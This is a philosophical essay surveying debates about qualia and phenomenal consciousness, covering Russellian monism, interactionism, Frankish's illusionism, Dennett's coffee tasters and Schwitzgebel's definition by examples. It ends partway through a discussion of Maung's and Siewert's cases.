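Strawson believes that Descartes and the philosophers Strawson calls deniers both wrongly thought they knew enough about matter to be sure that it could not have experiences. Strawson is a materialist, and holds that pain is wholly a matter of what goes on in the brain. But physicists describe the world in numbers and equations, which capture how things are structured and leave open what has that structure. Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington made this point in the 1920s, and Strawson calls it "the silence of physics".

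Goff defends Russellian monism. Physicists define mass by what it does, which is to attract other masses and resist acceleration. Neuroscientists describe a brain state by its effects and its chemical components, chemists describe those components by their effects and their physical parts, and physicists describe the most basic parts only by what they do. Russellian monists think that things must also have an inner nature that makes them do what they do, and that the inner nature of some brain states is a felt quality.

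Goff's example is hunger. Suppose that people feel hungry whenever a certain part of the hypothalamus is active. Neuroscientists could find out what this activity does, including how it makes people look for food. The feeling of hunger would be what the activity is in itself, and the hungry person would know the activity by feeling it.

According to Russellian monists, the hurt of a burn is the inner nature of the brain activity that makes someone say "that hurts", so it helps to cause the words. They can accept all four of the claims that seemed to conflict, because they distinguish two meanings of "physical". On their view, felt qualities are non-physical in that physical scientists don't describe their nature, and according to Goff this is all that the cases of Mary and the zombie show. But felt qualities are physical in that they belong to the states that physical scientists refer to.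 Causal closure requires causes to be physical only in this second sense, and the hurt isn't a second cause of the words alongside the brain activity.

Many Russellian monists, including Goff, are also panpsychists, who think that even the simplest particles have some form of experience. Frankish objects that this requires "huge profligacy" with felt qualities. Goff replies that monists don't have to be panpsychists and can restrict experience to the creatures people already credit with it. Panpsychists must explain how billions of tiny experiences combine into one person's hunger, which philosophers call the combination problem. Monists who instead give particles some other, unfelt nature must explain how it adds up to a feeling, which looks like the hard problem again.

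The feeling may also have less influence than it first appears to. Chalmers likes the idea that experience plays the underlying causal role in the brain, but he notes that the structure of brain processes seems enough to explain what people say about experience, whatever the inner nature of those processes. If the inner nature of the hypothalamic activity had been an itch, or no feeling at all, the person would still have looked for food and called the state hunger. It then seems lucky that the state feels like hunger, which is the puzzle about harmony that Cutter and Crummett raised.

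Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that feelings are causal powers by nature, so pain must push people towards avoidance. On a strong version of this view, nothing unfelt could play the same role, and the match between pain and avoidance is not luck. Defenders of the strong version would have to explain why a simple robot that backs away from heat isn't a counterexample.

Some philosophers go further and make experience the basis of everything. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a form of idealism while arguing that it is permissible to switch off a machine that begs to stay on. They hold that a single field of existence underlies nature, like an ocean in which living things are whirlpools and lifeless objects are ripples. They treat a brain as the way a living subject looks from outside, so brain activity is the outward appearance of experience rather than something experience passively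 observes.

Bekkers and Ciaunica admit that they have yet to explain how separate living subjects form within the field. A more basic difficulty is that they treat unfelt experience as fundamental. They distinguish the felt side of experience from simply undergoing life, which they think continues in dreamless sleep. A patient whose toe a surgeon removes under anaesthetic, for example, undergoes the loss without feeling it. They therefore still have to explain why some of this undergoing hurts, and to that extent the hard problem remains.

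### Whether science could settle the matter

Goff suspects that many people reject qualia because science has been so successful without them. He answers that Galileo made this success possible by leaving them out. In 1623 Galileo located colours, tastes and smells in the soul of the perceiver, which left a material world of size, shape, position and motion that mathematics could fully describe. Physicists have done extremely well with what remained, but their success is no evidence that the part Galileo set aside doesn't exist.

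*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (Love, 2026) argues that the hard problem is not a scientific problem, because scientists look for results that any observer could check, while a felt quality exists only from one point of view. Love recommends testing any scientific claim about consciousness by replacing the word with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether the result sounds absurd, as "the Meaning of Life as Integrated Information" does. He accepts that researchers can study which brain activity goes with which reports, just as pollsters can find out when people say their lives are meaningful. He is as critical of panpsychists as of Dennett, because he doesn't see how anyone could test the laws panpsychists propose to link matter with experience.

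Love's view is more anti-reductive than anti-physicalist. He cites with approval Donald Davidson's position that mental events may be physical events even though no physical description captures them as mental. This lets him keep qualia without saying whether they affect behaviour. The comparison with the meaning of life fails here, because people think pain causes behaviour, such as saying "that hurts", and nobody thinks the meaning of life does. Scientists can investigate what causes those words, and if they find a complete cause in the brain, Love still has to say whether the pain is part of it.

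### A mind that acts on the body

Interactionist dualists reject Closure and think that what the person says in the stove example has no complete physical cause. They can therefore accept the most natural account of the example, in which the person says "that hurts" because it hurts.

Paul Churchland has argued that this would break the conservation laws. Goff replies, following the physicalist Papineau, that a mental force could return whatever energy it took, as gravity does when it slows a rising ball and speeds it up again as it falls. Goff also complains that philosophers often state Closure but rarely defend it, though Papineau does defend it with an argument from the study of neurons.

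Some interactionists use quantum mechanics to explain how consciousness could affect the physical world. In some versions of the theory, a physical system develops into a combination of many alternative outcomes, called branches, until a "collapse" selects one. These interactionists suggest that consciousness causes the collapse. Chalmers doubts that this can explain what people say, because a person may well say "I am conscious" in many of the branches that the collapse does not select. If so, the words have an explanation that precedes the collapse and does not require consciousness. An interactionist has to give experience a more specific role, such as making a particular group of neurons fire that otherwise would not.

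If interactionism is true, some neurons fire in ways that physical causes alone don't explain. Physiologists have not found such a neuron, although nobody has traced every influence on a neuron in the brain of someone in pain. Interactionism is unusual among the views that keep qualia because an experiment could in principle confirm it, whereas physicalist realists, Russellian monists and idealists all make the same predictions about how neurons fire.

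## What is left of the concept once the explanatory gap is removed

Most physicalists who keep qualia use a modest concept of them, close to Tye's broad one. They hold that the hurt of a burn is real but deny that it is private, impossible to describe or independent of everything the brain does. Some illusionists argue that the features these physicalists want to drop are the ones that create the explanatory gap, and that without them no felt quality is left.

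### The argument in steps

Felt qualities are traditionally said to differ from functional properties in being intrinsic, private (only the person having the experience can know them) and ineffable (nobody can put them into words). *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) adds a fourth traditional claim, that people apprehend their qualia directly.

1. The marks create the explanatory gap. Neuroscientists explain brain states by describing what they do, in terms that anyone can check. No such description could capture a quality that would be the same whatever it did, that only one person could inspect and that nobody could describe.
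2. Physicalists who want to remove the gap must therefore treat the marks as errors of introspection. Experiences seem to have them but don't.
3. If felt qualities still exist, they must be something without the marks. They must also be more than whatever makes people judge that they have qualities with the marks, because illusionists already accept that much.
4. Nobody can say what this something is. Every attempt either brings back one of the marks or describes a functional property.
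5. So physicalists who give up the marks have given up felt qualities too.

In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) distinguishes three candidates. Classic qualia have all the marks. Diet qualia are feels without the marks, and many physicalist realists believe in them. Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience lead the person having it to judge that it has classic qualia. By this definition, zero qualia need not feel like anything. In a remark quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish equates them with quasi-phenomenal properties and takes them to be the psychological impact that qualities in the world have on people.

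Realists and illusionists can both accept zero qualia, since something must lead people to make these judgements. They disagree about whether diet qualia are anything more. Suppose a defender says that diet qualia seem intrinsic, private and ineffable but may not be. Frankish asks what "seem" means. If it means that diet qualia dispose people to judge that they have these properties, they are just zero qualia. If it means another kind of seeming, the defender has to say what kind, and Frankish can think of nothing except the feel that full qualia were supposed to have. He concludes that the diet notion has no content of its own.

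The claim that the marks of qualia create the explanatory gap is open to doubt. If a scanner could show exactly what pain someone was in, and a gifted writer could describe it perfectly, the pain would be neither private nor ineffable, but Levine could still ask why that brain state felt that way. Being intrinsic seems to matter more, but physical things have intrinsic properties too, such as the chemical make-up of a nerve fibre, and these create no gap. The gap seems to come from the idea that a feel is neither functional nor physical. Physicalist realists already reject that idea, and they can say that pain still has a feel without it. The illusionist has to show that it does not.

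### A toothache with its properties struck out

Suppose someone has a toothache caused by decay in a lower molar. The pain seems to be in that tooth. It throbs, is hard to ignore and is more like an earache than an itch. It also hurts, and the sufferer hates it, chews on the other side, takes painkillers, rings the dentist and struggles to describe it.

Almost everything on this list looks functional. The decay is the pain's cause, and the painkillers and the phone call are among its effects. The pain's location is where the brain represents the damage as being. Its throbbing is a rise and fall in how strongly it holds attention, and its likeness to an earache shows in how the sufferer might confuse the two. Hating it is a reaction that some people lack. Frankish's *Not Disillusioned* mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing. Even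 the difficulty of describing the pain is a fact about what the sufferer can say.

Once all this is removed, only the hurt remains, and little of it. A pain that held no attention, resembled no other sensation and gave nobody any wish for relief would be an odd sort of hurt. A realist may insist that the way it feels remains. If that feel could stay the same while everything else about the toothache changed, it is intrinsic in the sense that physicalists wanted to drop. If the toothache's other properties determine the feel, removing them removes it too.

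A physicalist might say instead that the feel is a physical property of the nerve activity, such as its rate of firing. Dennett considers this idea in his reply to Sydney Shoemaker, who defined qualia modestly as the qualitative features by which experiences resemble and differ from one another. Two visual experiences may resemble each other physiologically, but defenders of qualia say this resemblance doesn't count, because introspection can't reveal it. Some of Dennett's visual states also share a tendency to make him think about going to bed. Introspection does reveal this tendency, but hardly anyone would call it a quale. Dennett suspects that people who call some features "phenomenal" and not others are relying on the old marks of qualia without admitting it.

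But striking out properties in this way proves less than it seems to. Someone who struck out everything about water that follows from its being H2O would find nothing left, but would be wrong to conclude that there is no water. A functionalist can say that the hurt is some combination of the properties on the list, and an identity theorist can say that the hurt is the nerve activity that has those properties. Introspection doesn't reveal that pain is nerve activity, just as touching a warm cup doesn't reveal that heat is moving molecules. The toothache is a problem only for realists who want the hurt to be one more item alongside the others. Many realists seem to want this when they complain that a functional account leaves out the feel.

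### Two coffee tasters

Dennett thinks this mistake starts with harmless remarks, such as that orange juice tastes different after pancakes and maple syrup. People then suppose that there is a way the juice tastes that they could in principle separate from whatever affects the drinker and from all the drinker's reactions. He tests this idea with a story about Chase and Sanborn, whose job at Maxwell House is to keep the coffee tasting the same year after year.

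After six years, Chase admits that he no longer enjoys the coffee. He says that it tastes the same as when he arrived, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn doesn't enjoy it any more either, but he thinks his standards haven't changed. He says that the coffee tastes different to him now, and he suspects that something has gone wrong with his taste buds. He says he would still love the original taste if he could get it.

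Either man could be wrong. Chase's experiences may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed while his experiences stayed the same, as when an adult returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than he remembers. Each man's experiences and standards may also both have changed a little.

Tests would help. If Chase can't match coffees he tasted minutes apart, nobody should trust his memory of how coffee tasted six years ago. A fault early in Sanborn's taste pathways would support his claim that the coffee now tastes different to him. But behavioural tests measure the combined result of a taste and the reaction to it, so they can't distinguish a small change in the taste from a small change in the reaction. Chase's own judgement has the same limit, and Dennett thinks it is usually worse evidence than outside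 observers could gather.

Like the case of the wine drinker, this is awkward for people who believe in full qualia. Believers in diet qualia can accept that Chase may be mistaken, but they have to say what he would be mistaken about. If it is a change in his taste system or his standards, zero qualia are enough. If it is some further fact that neither he nor any test could reveal, that fact is even better hidden than full qualia, which the person who has them was supposed to know.

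Realists can answer that some facts can't be discovered. Nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but he presumably ate something. Dennett needs to show that nothing would make either story about Chase true, and his case depends on how hard it is to say what a taste is apart from its causes and effects. An identity theorist can say that a taste is the activity at a particular stage of processing, though it isn't obvious how anyone would find out which stage.

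Dennett also expects people to reply that they know how things are with them right now. He compares them to a man Wittgenstein imagined, who says he knows how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head. The man can't be wrong, but only because he hasn't claimed anything. Dennett dismisses the reply too quickly, because telling green grass from grey rock, as in Irvine and Sprevak's example, isn't trivial. However, an illusionist can treat it as an ability to discriminate.

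*Not Disillusioned* describes another of Dennett's examples, which doesn't depend on distant memories. Experimenters repeatedly change a colour in an image, with a brief interruption each time, and people often fail to notice. Dennett asks whether their felt colours were changing before they noticed. If so, people have little authority about their own qualia. If the felt colours changed only when people noticed, qualia look like products of judgement, as illusionists think. Anyone who doesn't know the answer has to explain what could settle it.

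Believers in diet qualia can say that the felt colours changed unnoticed, since they have already given up direct apprehension. They must then accept that their felt colours might be changing all the time without their knowing. This is odd, because the main reason for believing in felt colours was that people notice them.

### Four options for a physicalist

Some people who favour illusionism reach a similar conclusion by sorting physicalist views according to two questions. One is whether there are deep facts about experience. Whether a yellow lump is gold is a deep fact, because fool's gold can look much the same but is made of different atoms. A deep fact about pain would lie beneath everything that people in pain do, say and judge. The other question is whether scientists can explain consciousness with the kinds of concepts they already have.

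| | There are deep facts about experience | There are only superficial facts, such as what people do and judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists need radically new ideas** | Nobody can say what these ideas would be | Possible, but nothing seems to call for new ideas |
| **Ordinary science is enough** | Every explanation seems to leave out the feel | Workable, but seems to talk around the feel |

Physicists have sometimes needed radical ideas, such as quantum theory, to explain the light that hot objects give off. But early quantum models, if true, would clearly have explained such things, whereas nobody has proposed a physical theory that, if true, would clearly explain the hurt of a toothache. Most physicalist realists therefore hope that ordinary science will explain the deep facts. The objection is that people can imagine the feel of a toothache being different, or absent, however much scientists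 explain about the brain. That seems to leave only the illusionist's combination of superficial facts and ordinary science.

The example of gold suggests that the objection is too strong. Being gold is a deep fact, and scientists explain it in ordinary terms, by the 79 protons in the nucleus of each atom. To rule out the same kind of explanation for pain, the critic has to rely on what people can imagine, as the zombie argument does, and defenders of phenomenal concepts have an account of why people can imagine zombies. Many people are convinced that pain, unlike gold, is something over and above any possible arrangement of matter, but illusionists think they are wrong, so it is strange for an illusionist to rely on their conviction.

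### Defining experience by examples

Frankish challenged realists to produce a notion of phenomenal consciousness that is substantial but includes nothing a physicalist must reject. Schwitzgebel took up the challenge in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. He thinks the usual kinds of definition fail. Nobody can break the concept into parts, as geometers do with "rectangle". Defining it by what consciousness does would be contentious, because philosophers disagree about whether it does anything. Defining it by synonyms such as "qualia" invites the same challenge. Mandik makes a similar complaint about terms that philosophers define by one another.

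Schwitzgebel therefore gives examples, as someone might explain "furniture" by listing tables and lamps and excluding sinks and vacuum cleaners. His positive examples include the colours people see when they press on their closed eyes, a tune they imagine, the fear they feel after a near-accident, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fat in the gut, and the knowledge that six times four is twenty-four when one isn't thinking about it. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. A decaying tooth can be an example of both kinds. The decay may go unfelt for months before the tooth starts to ache, and most people will recognise the difference at once.

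This definition includes none of the marks. Schwitzgebel says that experiences need not be intrinsic, private or ineffable, and he guesses that general claims of this kind are false. But he wants the concept to leave room for people to wonder how experience could arise from matter. The wonder need not last. Someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until a little algebra shows that it never does.

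Schwitzgebel also explains how the definition could fail. Readers might think of a contrived feature, such as being disposed to judge that one is having wonderful experiences, instead of the obvious one. Or the positive examples might have nothing important in common, in which case the definition would not pick out a real category.

In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish replies that Schwitzgebel has identified the category that theorists should study, but in terms so innocent that illusionists can accept it. They agree that an aching tooth differs from one that is decaying unnoticed, and that people can tell the difference by introspection. They can also agree that all the positive examples share a feature. For illusionists, this feature is having properties that dispose people to judge that the experiences have felt qualities in a richer sense. So Frankish thinks Schwitzgebel has given a neutral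 description of what needs explaining, but has not found a substantial notion that illusionists must reject. A report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supports Frankish on this point, because it defines phenomenal consciousness by examples and also assumes illusionism.

Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't exclude Frankish's theory. Schwitzgebel told readers not to think of a disposition to judge, but he was explaining how to understand the term, and he allows that scientists may later find that the feature is functional. Similarly, people can learn the word "water" from rain and lakes without thinking of hydrogen, even though water is H2O.

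Frankish's reply also creates a problem for the argument that diet qualia are empty. If Schwitzgebel's definition works, "phenomenal consciousness" refers to something real without relying on the marks. We might then seem free to say either that felt qualities exist and are zero qualia, or that only zero qualia exist.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that the disagreement is about terminology. Niikawa collects philosophers' main definitions of phenomenal consciousness and asks whether anyone could reasonably doubt that it exists under each one. According to the standard definition, there is something it is like to have a headache because people feel some way when they have one. Niikawa thinks even illusionists accept that people feel something, in the ordinary sense of "feel", when they have a headache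 but not when a hair naturally falls out. The table shows the results when Niikawa adds other conditions to this definition.

| What the definition includes | Can anyone reasonably doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists? |
|---|---|
| Only that there is something it is like | No |
| People can point to it inwardly | No |
| It seems to differ from physical and functional properties | No |
| It does differ from physical and functional properties | Yes |
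| It includes experienced colours, tastes and smells | No |
| It is ineffable, intrinsic or private | Yes |
| If it appears to people that they feel something, they do | Depends on whether the definition also requires a difference from physical and functional properties |

Niikawa points out that many realists deny that experience is ineffable, intrinsic or private. These realists don't include such properties in the definition of phenomenal consciousness, so they think it could lack them and still exist. Niikawa concludes that illusionists, unlike realists, define phenomenal consciousness as something different from physical and functional properties. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish approved in September 2025, is consistent with this. It describes his view as holding that experiences are real but lack "irreducibly subjective" qualities, and physicalist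 realists also deny that anything is irreducibly subjective. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, thinks that any plausible physicalist theory must include some illusionism, and notes that on some theories the difference between weak and strong illusionism is only verbal.

Niikawa's diagnosis explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other, but the word "feel" may be ambiguous too. If Chalmers is right that illusionists can accept feeling pain only in a weak sense, the two sides agree about headaches only because they mean different things by "feel". A physicalist realist needs a meaning that is richer than the illusionist's but doesn't make feelings non-physical. Diet qualia were supposed to provide one, so even after Niikawa's survey we still need to say what they are.

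### Accepting the collapse and rejecting physicalism

Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that there is no stable position between illusionism and rejecting physicalism. He thinks people learn what phenomenal red is by contrasting it with the red of a flower. Everyone can see the flower's red, but each person can introspect only the phenomenal red it causes in them. Saying that phenomenal red is a physical property is therefore like saying that "square" and "circle" are two conceptions of one shape. Some physicalists reply that phenomenal concepts carry no information about what they refer to and so can't conflict with physics. Tartaglia answers that if that were so, the problem of consciousness would never have arisen.

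If this is right, it shows at most that physicalism rules out felt qualities, not that physicalism is true. A dualist who is certain that felt qualities exist can use the same argument to conclude that physicalism is false. Tartaglia, unusually, accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism.

One of Tartaglia's reasons is that physicalist illusionists leave people's judgements about experience without evidence. If there is no red patch anywhere, in the world or in the brain, then something causes a person to judge that there is one, but nothing justifies the judgement. He compares the urge to make such judgements to Tourette's syndrome. His other reason is that people used experience to work out their physical picture of the world. If Egyptologists had relied on one book for a thousand years and then found it completely unreliable, they would have to doubt much of what they believed about Ancient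 Egypt. He thinks physicalists are in the same position once they call experience an illusion.

Tartaglia suggests that waking life is like a dream. A dreamer who wondered which brain states were his experiences would naturally think of the head he has in the dream. But that head isn't real, and the brain that matters is in the head on the pillow. Tartaglia proposes that waking experience likewise belongs to a reality outside the world of space and time that scientists describe. He thinks we can say nothing substantial about this reality, and that scientists can ignore it.

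Frankish replies in *Not Disillusioned* that illusionists reject only the felt aspect of experience. Someone who judges that there is a red postbox ahead can be right, if red is a way surfaces reflect light, because evolution has tuned perception to track such things. He also doubts that a reality nobody can say anything substantial about would explain anything. On tracking, Tartaglia answers that the shapes people find in their experience are as illusory as the colours, so they can't be a guide to real shapes. But a false picture can still carry reliable information. An old map may show sea monsters and still have the coastline right, which sailors can check by sailing along it. Scientists can likewise check their readings against other instruments and other observers. So Tartaglia gives physicalists a reason to explain why perception is reliable, but not a good reason to abandon physicalism.

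### Whether a thin concept is an empty one

In 1600 nobody knew that water is H2O or that heat is the motion of molecules. People could still talk sensibly about both, because they had learned the words from examples and knew what water and heat did. Their concepts included little about what these things are made of, but they were not empty. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends realism about experience in a similar way. According to *Not Disillusioned*, he argues that people learn words for felt qualities by pointing to examples, so if the examples have something physical in common, the words refer to it.

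Frankish answers that a word people learn by pointing can also pick up a description, and that if the description is radically wrong, continuing to use the word is misleading. Dennett similarly says that a biologist could use *élan vital* as a name for DNA, but that this would be foolish given what the term used to mean. Scientists have sometimes kept an old word and sometimes dropped it. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. When scientists gave up the theory, they dropped "caloric" and kept "heat", because people had always known heat by its effects and only the belief in the fluid was mistaken.

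The hurt of a toothache could be real, like heat, or nonexistent, like caloric. If Levine is right that people understood heat entirely by its causal role, removing everything functional from the concept of heat would leave nothing, yet heat exists. The concept of hurt is equally sound if "hurt" means whatever feature an aching tooth shares with Schwitzgebel's other examples. But a realist who uses the word this way can no longer object that a functional account must leave something out. Realists who agree with Levine that the concept of pain includes something more can't use heat to show that the extra part has content, and have to say what it is. So the emptiness argument works against them, but not against those who think of hurt as they think of heat.

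Shabasson makes the stronger claim that four realist pictures of phenomenal consciousness are all incoherent. This charge applies better to full qualia than to diet qualia, because a concept needs some content before its parts can conflict.

Even a thin concept may fail to pick out a single thing. When Francis Bacon listed examples of heat in 1620, he included herbs that burn the tongue. Scientists later found that most of his examples had something in common that the herbs lacked, so they kept the concept and dropped the herbs. Frankish thinks that concepts of felt qualities may instead track a mixture of physical properties that share nothing except that they all trigger the concept. In that case Schwitzgebel's definition would fail by his own standard, because his examples would share no important feature. If neuroscientists instead find one process behind toothaches, imagined tunes and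 dreams that is absent from the negative examples, realists will have something to call phenomenal consciousness, and illusionists will have to explain why the term doesn't apply to it.

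## Whether something can seem to be so without being experienced

Illusionists say that toothaches, imagined tunes and dreams only seem to have felt qualities. Many critics think this claim refutes itself, because nothing can seem to be so unless someone experiences it that way. William Seager calls this the obvious argument, and Maung (2023) quotes it in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*.

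1. If consciousness is an illusion, it merely seems to exist.
2. If anything seems to exist, that seeming is a state of consciousness.
3. So consciousness exists.

Strawson made the same argument in The New York Review of Books in 2018, writing that any illusion of experience is already an example of experience. Thomas Nagel, reviewing one of Dennett's books there in 2017, said that every illusion is a conscious experience, and cited Descartes' claim that nobody can be deluded about being conscious. Nagel gave Descartes' reason in the New Statesman in 2023. According to Descartes, people perceive objects through their experiences, which may mislead them about the objects, but they are aware of the experiences directly, so the experiences have the qualities they appear to have.

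Throughout the argument, "consciousness" has to mean the felt side of experience. Illusionists accept that people are awake, notice things and can report them, so they could accept the conclusion that people are conscious in only that sense. Step 2 therefore has to mean that whenever something seems to exist, someone has an experience with a felt quality.

### Two senses of "seems"

Dennett pointed out in 1991 that "seems" is ambiguous. When people say that a stick half under water seems bent, they are usually describing how it looks. But Maung gives the example of someone saying it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than the observable universe has stars. This speaker is reporting a judgement, which need not have any look or feel.

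Illusionists use the second sense, so they take step 1 to mean that people are disposed to judge, wrongly, that they have felt qualities. They accept that step but deny step 2, because a disposition to judge need not feel like anything. If a critic insists on the first sense, illusionists will deny step 1 instead. The argument needs a single sense in which both steps are true, and illusionists don't think there is one.

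Seeming can't simply be believing, though. The philosopher Colin McGinn points out that someone who suspects a hallucination may disbelieve what still seems to be there. People also believe that the Sun is 93 million miles away without its seeming so. Kammerer's functional definition of appearing, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, can deal with both cases, because it requires only a momentary disposition to believe, one that withstands what the person knows. The person who suspects a hallucination still has this disposition but overrides it. The belief about the Sun doesn't meet the requirement, because it depends on what people have learned, and they would give it up if astronomers revised the figure.

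A realist may object that this gets the explanation backwards. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal, which is why people are inclined to believe that they are, and an inclination can't explain itself. Illusionists can reply that the look is a state of the visual system that represents the lines as unequal and causes the inclination. The two sides still disagree about whether this state also has a felt quality.

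Frankish (2025) develops the reply in *Consciousness is not what it seems*. If you stare at a deep purple-blue patch for a minute and then look at a white wall, the wall will at first look yellow. The eye has adapted to the patch, so the wall sets off the reactions that a yellow surface normally would, including thoughts, associations and emotions. Someone who knows about after-images will distrust these reactions but can't stop them. Frankish thinks that people who say the wall seems yellow are reporting this pattern of reactions, and that nothing yellow need exist in their minds.

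In a remark quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish compares felt qualities to a still picture of a spiral that seems to turn, though nothing turns in the picture or in the brain. But a realist can say that the viewer still has an experience as of movement, so the example doesn't show that something can seem to be so without being experienced.

Frankish has a more useful example. Many people assume that they see in rich colour and detail right to the edges of their view. But if you keep your eyes on one point while someone holds up objects at the edge, you will find it hard to identify the objects or their colours. Frankish's explanation is that the eyes constantly dart about collecting detail, and people mistake detail they could easily get for detail they have. The false impression consists of mistaken beliefs and expectations, since it can't be a second visual experience that really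 is detailed to the edges. So people's own experience can seem, in the judgement sense, to have a feature it lacks.

Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, thinks that the reports Dennett relies on show only that the small details of how things appear are indeterminate, and that seeming is still different from judging. The edge-of-view example is compatible with this, since vision at the edges might be sketchy and still have a feel. The example shows less than illusionists need, but it does show that people can be wrong about what their experience is like, and that not every seeming about experience is a further experience.

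### Why seeming feels beyond doubt

Illusionists also have to explain why people treat their reports of how things seem as final. A friend may convince you that a dress isn't yellow, but not that it doesn't seem yellow to you. Frankish compares such reports to a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the fire alarm is going off. The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Likewise, people's reaction to yellow things includes a tendency to say that they are yellow, or at least seem yellow, so a sincere report that something seems yellow is an instance of the reaction it reports.

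This explains why Descartes might have been so sure of how things seemed to him, even without direct contact with felt qualities. But it makes people authorities only on their own reactions. A realist will say that people are also certain of the yellow look itself, which the fire alarm example doesn't explain.

Kammerer explains more of this certainty by proposing that people have an inborn theory of mind, which rules out an experience that merely appears to exist. He agrees that illusionism is contradictory in the everyday sense of "appear", which comes from that theory. He therefore says that people appear to have felt experiences in the functional sense but not in the everyday sense. Step 2 seems obvious to them because they can't help thinking with the everyday concept.

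Strawson and Dennett argued about this in 2018. Dennett wrote in a letter that he had never called conscious experience an illusion. He thought the illusion was that people are directly acquainted with special properties called qualia, and that being under this illusion does not amount to having qualia. Strawson replied that to seem to have qualia is already to have them. He also quoted a 2007 paper in which Dennett said that there are "no real seemings" and that people's judgements are about qualia in the way novels are about their characters. John Updike's character Rabbit Angstrom, for example, seems like a real person but is not one.

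Nagel recognizes that Dennett can avoid the contradiction by treating experiences as beliefs. On Nagel's reading of Dennett, the red stripes in a person's visual field as they look at the American flag are like the Santa Claus a child believes in. He objects that this view asks people to disregard what is plainly in front of them. This objection differs from the charge that illusionism contradicts itself, and it brings back the question of how much weight to give the obviousness of experience.

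### Misrepresentation without a viewer

Some recent critics argue that judgements can't produce an illusion without experience. In *The Illusion of Illusionism*, the philosopher Raymond Tallis says that misrepresentation requires presentation to a conscious subject. A cloud's reflection in a puddle, for example, represents the cloud only when somebody looks at it. If he is right, the illusion that illusionists describe requires consciousness, and explaining how matter deceives itself is harder than explaining how it can feel anything.

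But a laptop's software can put the battery at 40% when it is nearly empty. Tallis would presumably say that the figure represents nothing until somebody reads it. Yet the laptop uses the figure to control when it dims the screen and shuts down, so it will behave wrongly whether or not anybody is looking. In this functional sense, a physical system can misrepresent its own state. The laptop has nothing like the human conviction of having an inner life, which illusionists still have to explain, but Tallis's general principle doesn't show that they can't.

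In *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, Karak (2024) points out that illusionists replace the question of why experiences have seemings with the question of why they seem to have them, and asks why anyone should trust the second seeming if the first is false. But illusionists don't trust the second seeming. They conclude that felt qualities are illusory because of arguments about physics and the brain, not because of any further appearance.

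Karak is more convincing in saying that Kammerer's theory might explain why we are so strongly convinced that our experiences have felt qualities without giving any reason to think this conviction false. Kammerer accepts this, so illusionists need separate arguments that the conviction is mistaken, such as the claim that felt qualities have no place in a physical world.

*Establishing Illusionism* challenges those arguments with what it calls the pre-illusion problem. Illusionists start by claiming that physical science can't accommodate felt qualities. The paper argues that to know this, they must know what felt qualities are like, which people can learn only by having them. Illusionists must therefore have had the qualities they deny. If they instead say that felt qualities are not really private or directly known, they lose their reason for rejecting those qualities.

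However, people know that a perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, although nobody has ever had one, because they only need an idea of what it would do. Illusionists can similarly say that felt qualities, as people conceive of them, would resist physical explanation if they existed. The paper's answer is that imagination and speculation cannot supply an idea of a felt quality. Illusionists reject this, and Frankish's language game and Kammerer's inborn theory are attempts to explain where the idea comes from. If these attempts fail, illusionism is in serious trouble, but the reason is Balog's challenge to explain how people could have simple concepts of qualities that nothing has. The claim that deniers must first accept what they deny adds little to that challenge.

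### Maung's three cases

Maung accepts that the judgement sense of "seems" lets illusionists avoid contradiction but argues that it doesn't otherwise help them, because explaining how people come to judge that they are conscious doesn't show that they are wrong. This is true, but illusionists offered this sense only to show that their view is coherent. Maung also tries to show that experience and judgement can diverge, using three cases, the last two from the philosopher Charles Siewert.

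A newborn baby can't yet form judgements about its own experience, so it can't be under an illusion about it. But according to Maung the baby is conscious, so its experience must be real. An illusionist can agree that the baby is under no illusion and say that it has no felt qualities either. It still has states that register damage, make it cry and make it hard to settle, and on Frankish's account conscious experience consists of such widespread reactions.

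Maung's case therefore assumes that the baby's states are felt, which illusionists deny. It does count against the view that being in pain is the same as judging that one is in pain, since that would imply that newborns are never in pain. Illusionists don't have to hold this view, because they can distinguish a pain from the later belief that it has a felt quality.

Someone looks at a white box while the white bulb lighting it slowly turns red. They judge throughout that the box is white, but it comes to look red. Maung concludes that at the end they have a red experience without a matching judgement.

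Almost everyone would agree that something about the look has changed, so this case doesn't assume felt qualities from the start. An illusionist can answer that the viewer makes more than one judgement. *Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* (2015) proposes that colour appearance often has six dimensions, three for the material and three for the light falling on it. The first three can stay the same while the others change. *A puzzle about how things look* describes an orange shirt that we seem to see both as orange all over and as having two parts that differ in colour. The person with the box could judge that the box is still white and that the light on it has turned red.

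If the bulb changes so slowly that the viewer doesn't notice, there may be no second judgement. The viewer might still be disposed to make one, for example by choosing a pink sample when asked what the box now looks like. If they had no such disposition, and their brain responded to the box just as it had at the start, it would be hard to say what showed that their experience had changed. The case refutes the simple view that a thing looks whatever colour people judge it to be, but not the view that its look is a large set of dispositions.

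**Blurred sight and blindsight.** People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and can respond correctly to some things they say they don't see. An illusionist may say that ordinary sight differs because it supports much richer judgements. Siewert responds by comparing blindsight with very blurred ordinary sight. A person with either may be able to judge only that there is something roundish on the left, but only the person with blurred sight has a visual experience.

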